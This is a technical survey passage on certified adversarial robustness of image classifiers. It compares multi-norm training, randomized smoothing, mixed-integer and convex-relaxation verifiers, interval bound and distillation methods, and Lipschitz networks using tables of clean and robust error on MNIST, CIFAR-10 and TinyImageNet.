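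In *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) introduce CURE, a framework for training networks with provable guarantees in several norms. They call it the first multi-norm certified training framework, although MMR-Universal came several years earlier. CURE aligns the bounds for different norms and combines certified training with ordinary training. It can train a network from scratch or fine-tune one that already has a guarantee in one norm.

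According to the version published in 2026, CURE improves on earlier certified training and raises robustness to the union of perturbations to 32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For MMR-Universal, the verifiers certified 79.2% of the MNIST images and 35.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. These results don't show which method is better, because the perturbation sizes differ and the certified share depends heavily on them. CURE also improves robustness to geometric changes and patches that were not part of the training.

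Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to this majority vote, not to the network itself. Gaussian noise gives an $l_2$ guarantee and uniform noise an $l_1$ guarantee. Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, train for both and report larger average certified radii in both norms.

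Smoothing is less suited to $l_\infty$ than to $l_1$ or $l_2$. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, if a method uses only the predicted labels of noisy inputs, the $l_\infty$ radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. The limits for $l_1$ and $l_2$ do not shrink with the dimension.

Attack-tested defences are now being tried on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to a suitable combination of several expert networks. Its accuracy under the union of $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ attacks was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100. The best earlier method it was tested against scored 15.86% and 37.52%. These figures are not certified, so stronger attacks could lower them.

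## Verifying the trained network and comparing it with other methods

Three percentages describe a finished network at a stated norm and radius: the clean error, the robust error that attacks demonstrate, and the robust error that verifiers cannot rule out. The true robust error lies between the last two. One way to measure all three without wasting computation is:

1. Choose the norm, the radius and the test images before training.
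2. Measure the clean error.
3. Attack every correctly classified image. The misclassified images and the successful attacks together give the lower bound.
4. Run a convex relaxation on the images that survived. It takes little computation and proves many of them robust.
5. Run an exact verifier with a time limit on the rest. Any adversarial example it finds raises the lower bound, and any image it leaves undecided counts towards the upper bound.

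The evaluation code of Croce and colleagues combines the same tools and counts an image as certified if either verifier succeeds. They expect evaluating 100 MNIST images to take about 6 minutes for a convolutional network trained with both the maximum margin regularizer (MMR) and attacked images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, they suggest starting with about five images because certification can take a very long time.

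The gap between the two bounds is the share of undecided images. A small gap means that the verifiers settled nearly every image, but the network may still be easy to attack. On traffic signs at an $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255, the bounds for an MMR-trained convolutional network were 49.5% and 49.6%, so an attacker can fool it on about half of the images. For an adversarially trained network they were 29.5% and 81.0%, so the bounds don't show which of the two is more robust. They prove that one network is more robust than another on a set of images only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound.

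Error rates measured on fewer images are less precise. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for an error rate near 50% and about 0.6 points for one near 4%.

### Mixed-integer verification and convex relaxation

Mixed-integer verification turns the search for an adversarial example into a set of linear constraints plus some yes-or-no variables. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an efficient version. Suppose that a ReLU receives $z$ and outputs $y$, and that $z$ stays between the limits $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ over the perturbation ball. A binary variable $a$ records whether the neuron is on:

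$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the constraints force $y = 0$, and if $a = 1$, they force $y = z$. The affine layers, the $l_\infty$ ball and the condition that another class scores at least as high as the predicted one are also linear. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the prediction is robust. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because either $y = 0$ throughout the ball or $y = z$ throughout it.

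With $k$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^k$ combinations of states, but the solver rarely has to try them all. It fixes some of the binary variables and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If no rival class can match the predicted class's score even in this easier problem, the solver discards every combination with those fixed values.

Letting all the binary variables vary between 0 and 1 gives the convex relaxation. Eliminating $a$ from the constraints leaves

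$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l},$$

which is the triangle from the section on neighbouring regions. Wong and Kolter don't solve the resulting linear program. Every feasible point of its dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the lead, so they pick one with a formula. This is fast enough to use as a training loss.

In one example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each vary between $-1$ and 1, and the lead is $g = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Both ReLUs receive values between $-2$ and 2, so both are unstable.

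| Method | Largest sum of the two outputs | Lowest lead |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | −1.5 |
| Convex relaxation | 3 | −0.5 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 |

Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to output 2 at once, which no input achieves. At $(1,0)$, the relaxation allows each ReLU to output 1.5, although each receives only 1. An exact solver can prove robustness by checking three cases: the first ReLU off, both on, and the first on with the second off. In each case, relaxing any ReLU not yet fixed on or off gives a lead of at least 0.5.

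Both region boundaries in this example pass through the centre of the ball. Subtracting 2 from each ReLU's input moves the boundaries to an $l_\infty$ distance of 1, the edge of the ball. Both ReLUs then stay off, the lead is 2.5 everywhere in the ball, and all three methods agree. Moving region boundaries away leaves the exact solver with fewer cases and the relaxation with fewer triangles. In a deep network it also gives later layers narrower limits, which can make more neurons stable.

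### Solving time and unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues measured how long their verifier took on MNIST at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival classes ruled out in advance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, convex relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
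| Large convolutional, convex relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

The network with 500 ReLUs took longer to verify than the one with 48,064. The number of unstable neurons explains much, but not all, of the variation in verification time. The last two networks have about the same number of unstable neurons, but the verifier was almost seven times faster on the one where it could rule out most rival classes from the bounds on their scores alone.

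The limits $l$ and $u$ have to be tight for this to work. The verifier first computes them by interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons that might still be unstable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits for all valid images instead of for the ball, the average time on the first network rose from 3.5 seconds to 58 seconds. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with one symmetric limit, it rose to 4,598 seconds.

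### Checking attacks against exact answers

An exact verifier can also show how far estimates from attacks and relaxations are from the true robust error. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact error on the full MNIST test set for several networks trained with relaxations. For one of them, at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, projected gradient descent found a robust error of 4.11%, the exact value was 4.38%, and the earlier relaxation bound was 5.82%. For a network of the same shape at a radius of 0.4, the figures were 39.22%, 48.98% and 62.49%, so the attack missed nearly ten percentage points of the robust error. It was most likely to miss images whose robust radius was close to the test radius.

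The Carlini–Wagner attack overshot the exact $l_2$ radius given by the single-region theorem by at least 10% on 2,330 of the 12,630 traffic-sign images. Croce and colleagues report that the overshoot was at least 20% on 1,145 of them and 235% in the worst case. For all of these images, the nearest adversarial example lies in the same linear region as the image, so the scores are affine all the way to it, but the attack did not find it. If an image has a robust radius of 0.19 and the attack finds no adversarial example closer than 0.21, an evaluation at 0.2 that relies on the attack would wrongly count the image as robust.

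The overshoot is modest for most images, so the attack gives a reasonable estimate of average robustness. It is much less reliable for a single input, which is what a robustness guarantee covers.

### How MMR networks did in 2019

As the section on MMR training mentioned, a mixed-integer solver certified about 1% of 1,000 MNIST images for an ordinarily trained convolutional network and more than 99% for MMR-trained networks of the same shape. Croce and colleagues report that, at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes on the ordinary network, so it reached its 120-second limit on nearly every image. It took between 35 and 79 minutes on the MMR networks.

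The comparison with other training methods was closest on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the same small convolutional architecture at an $l_\infty$ radius of 2/255.

| Training | Clean error | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.63% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 27.04% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 38.91% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
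| ReLU-stability loss | 38.88% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| MMR | 34.61% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 35.38% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

Relaxation training was provably more robust than adversarial training on these images, but its clean error was almost 12 points higher. The upper bound for MMR with adversarial training is just above the lower bound for adversarial training alone, so the bounds in the table don't prove which of the two is more robust. The clean error of MMR with adversarial training was 3.5 points lower than that of relaxation training. MMR alone was clearly less robust than MMR with adversarial training.

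On the other datasets, neither MMR nor relaxation training was consistently better. All the networks in the next table are convolutional, and each range gives the lower and upper bounds on the robust error.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Relaxation: clean error | Relaxation: robust error | MMR and adversarial: clean error | MMR and adversarial: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $l_\infty$ 0.1 | 1.26% | 4.4% | 1.19% | 3.6% |
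| Fashion-MNIST, $l_\infty$ 0.1 | 21.73% | 32.4% | 14.50% | 26.6–30.7% |
| Traffic signs, $l_\infty$ 4/255 | 15.56% | 36.1–36.6% | 14.88% | 38.3–38.4% |
| MNIST, $l_2$ 0.3 | 1.11% | 2.2–6.0% | 2.12% | 4.6–9.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, $l_2$ 0.3 | 13.08% | 18.5–21.7% | 13.42% | 26.2–39.1% |
| Traffic signs, $l_2$ 0.2 | 14.33% | 28.7–34.7% | 15.35% | 32.1–33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ 0.1 | 40.24% | 43.9–49.0% | 37.75% | 43.9–53.3% |

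In $l_\infty$, MMR with adversarial training did best on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where its upper bounds are below the lower bounds for relaxation training. On traffic signs the order is reversed. In $l_2$, relaxation training has the lower upper bound on every dataset except traffic signs. The $l_2$ evaluation favours relaxation training because the exact solver ran out of time on almost every image. This left Wong and Kolter's relaxation as the only verifier, and their training minimizes exactly this bound. But attacks also did less damage to their networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the choice of verifier does not fully explain the advantage.

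On MNIST, MMR with adversarial training had a robust error of 3.6%, while the bounds for the ReLU-stability loss were 4.9% and 5.7%. The MMR figure comes from the first 1,000 test images and the others from all 10,000. The 1.3-point difference between 3.6% and 4.9% is about two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had nearly equal upper bounds on robust error, and the MMR network's clean error was 3.5 points lower.

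### A network may suit only one verifier

A network's verification results depend heavily on the verifier used. Liu and colleagues downloaded the published MMR networks and compared them with networks of the same architectures trained with their own polyhedral envelope method. The table shows robust error bounds for convolutional MNIST networks at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1.

| Training | Clean error | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | Mixed-integer solver |
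|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 1.21% | 100% | 4.44% | 4.40% |
| Interval bounds | 1.51% | 8.13% | 23.89% | 5.23% |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.19% | 100% | 9.49% | 3.60% |
| Polyhedral envelope and adversarial | 0.48% | 99.94% | 4.61% | 1.47% |

Interval arithmetic can certify only the network trained on interval bounds. The linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 23.89% on that network's robust error, although the exact value is 5.23%. Using one fast verifier can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order, and only the exact solver compares all the networks fairly.

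On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best polyhedral envelope network had an exact robust error of 47.87% and a clean error of 26.66%. Its robust error was roughly the same as with relaxation training, its clean error was roughly the same as with adversarial training, and both were lower than with MMR. Liu and colleagues attribute the high clean error of relaxation training to over-regularization. The Euclidean norm of all the weights was 18 in their relaxation-trained CIFAR-10 network, 38 in the MMR network and 95 in the polyhedral envelope network. They interpret the larger norm as a sign that the polyhedral envelope network kept more of its capacity.

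On MNIST with a larger network, polyhedral envelope training had a lower robust error than a method based on interval bounds at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, but a higher one at 0.3 and 0.4 (20.12% against 18.58% at 0.4). With a larger ball, more neurons are unstable and the linear bounds are looser. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that losses based on linear relaxations are less smooth than those based on intervals, which makes them harder to minimize.

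### Certified training today

Since then, research on $l_\infty$ guarantees has largely moved away from region boundaries. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) groups MMR, polyhedral envelopes and the ReLU-stability loss as earlier work that added geometric penalties to adversarial training. Today's leading methods combine adversarial training with interval bounds.

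Interval bound training uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs over the whole perturbation ball. It then computes a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each other class and puts these margins into the cross-entropy, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval arithmetic is the loosest of the common relaxations, yet networks trained with tighter ones have consistently done worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites two explanations: tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize, and interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are tight.

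Training on interval bounds alone still reduces clean accuracy too much. Current methods therefore mix the two losses. The simplest version is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an attacked image. A small $\alpha$ can be enough. On TinyImageNet, the adversarial distillation paper tried values between 0.0005 and 0.05. As $\alpha$ fell, clean accuracy rose, and certified accuracy rose with it up to a point before it dropped sharply.

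The mixed loss lies between a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. Any guarantee of robustness comes entirely from a verifier, usually a branch-and-bound program, that runs after training. The network can therefore keep unstable neurons, as long as there are few enough for the verifier to handle.

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for $l_\infty$ perturbations, as collected in the adversarial distillation paper. AD-CERT is that paper's method, and CC-Dist is De Palma's. Both use distillation, in which the new network learns to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. SortNet is not a ReLU network.

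| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| Mixed loss (MTL-IBP) | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

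On ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist certified 14.12% of the images at 1/255, with a clean accuracy of 28.62%.

The best MMR network of 2019 had a clean accuracy of 64.6% and a certified accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is about 15 points higher and its certified accuracy about 19 points higher, but part of this gain comes from a much larger seven-layer network and better verifiers rather than from training. On MNIST at 0.1, there has been little room for improvement. AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of the images, so its robust error is 1.47%, the same as that of the much smaller polyhedral envelope network.

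At 8/255, the best ReLU method is only about half a point better than interval bounds alone. Better verification would hardly help, because the limit is the network itself. AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks, reduces the accuracy of AD-CERT's network to 36.69%, less than one point above the accuracy the verifier proves. At 2/255, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and proven accuracy is 3.3 points.

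The small differences between the leading methods should be interpreted cautiously. When the adversarial distillation paper retrained CC-Dist with its own teacher and settings, CC-Dist certified 59.80% at 2/255 instead of the published 64.60%, though the paper acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the difference. *CTBENCH* found that much of the advantage claimed for recent algorithms disappears when older ones get equally careful training schedules, tuning and verification.

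*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest for verifiers in which all tools run on hardware of equal cost and read the same file formats, and participants fix their settings before the organizers publish the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. The contest compares the verifiers' scalability and speed, not training methods, and papers on training still set their own time limits. De Palma allows 600 seconds per image, while Croce and colleagues allow 120, and a longer limit can raise certified accuracy but not lower it.

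### Why region penalties gave way, and whether stable neurons still matter

MMR has no direct successor among the leading methods, likely for several reasons. A training step with MMR takes about as many passes through the network as the image has input values, while interval bounds take only a few. Its guarantee also requires a single linear region to contain the whole ball, but verifiers that can split neurons no longer need this. Finally, the affine function at the image gives little information about the network's behavior across a large ball, whereas attacks and interval bounds take the whole ball into account.

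The idea that a verifiable network should have few unstable neurons has survived, though. IBP-R, a penalty that De Palma evaluates, adds to adversarial training the sum of

$$\max(0, u)\cdot\max(0, -l)$$

over all neurons, with $l$ and $u$ from interval arithmetic. Each term is zero for a stable neuron and equals twice the area of the relaxation triangle for an unstable one. In the first layer it equals $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2 - z^2$ until the neuron's boundary leaves the $l_\infty$ ball, and zero afterwards. There it behaves much like MMR's region term with a target distance of $\varepsilon$, without the gradients.

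IBP-R remains competitive at small radii. In De Palma's repeated runs, it reached a certified accuracy of 60.84% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 25.95% on TinyImageNet, compared with 63.51% and 26.45% for a leading mixed loss. At 8/255, its results were so much worse that De Palma left it out of the distillation experiments.

Stability also appears in networks that aren't explicitly trained for it. *CTBENCH* finds that certified models have fewer active neurons. De Palma's networks are trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the same kind of penalty that accounted for most of the verification gains in the stability loss experiments.

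Adversarial training alone can produce networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classified 73.26% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The student distilled from it classified 70.71% correctly under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. Clean accuracy dropped from 88.23% for the teacher to 81.55% for the student. At 8/255 the drop was much larger, from 78.16% to 55.13%.

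Too much stability also does harm. Training with interval bounds alone pushes neurons towards stability more strongly than training with the mixed losses, and it gives certified accuracy nine points lower at 2/255. *CTBENCH* concludes that reducing regularization in the right way is crucial, especially at large radii. The best networks seem to be just stable enough for the verifier.

### Guarantees that don't depend on stable neurons

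SortNet's lead at 8/255 comes from a different approach. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, so a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes each class score by at most $\varepsilon$. The top score's margin over the runner-up can then shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so half that margin is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that this certificate needs only one forward pass. De Palma acknowledges that branch-and-bound is too slow to check each input to a real-time system, and suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

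Lipschitz-constrained networks are especially effective for $l_2$ perturbations. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to billions of parameters. Its baselines on CIFAR-10 include a network with 236 million parameters that certifies 64.8% of the images at an $l_2$ radius of 36/255 and 47.1% at 108/255. *LipNeXt* reports better results than these baselines on nearly every measure. With extra training data, making the networks larger raised their clean accuracy but lowered their certified accuracy.

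On full-size ImageNet photographs, the leading robustness guarantees come from certification pipelines that use diffusion models, which are generative models trained to remove noise. These pipelines typically apply randomized smoothing and use the diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy of the input before it is classified. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster. On ImageNet, it outperformed every leading method in the comparison except the diffusion pipelines.
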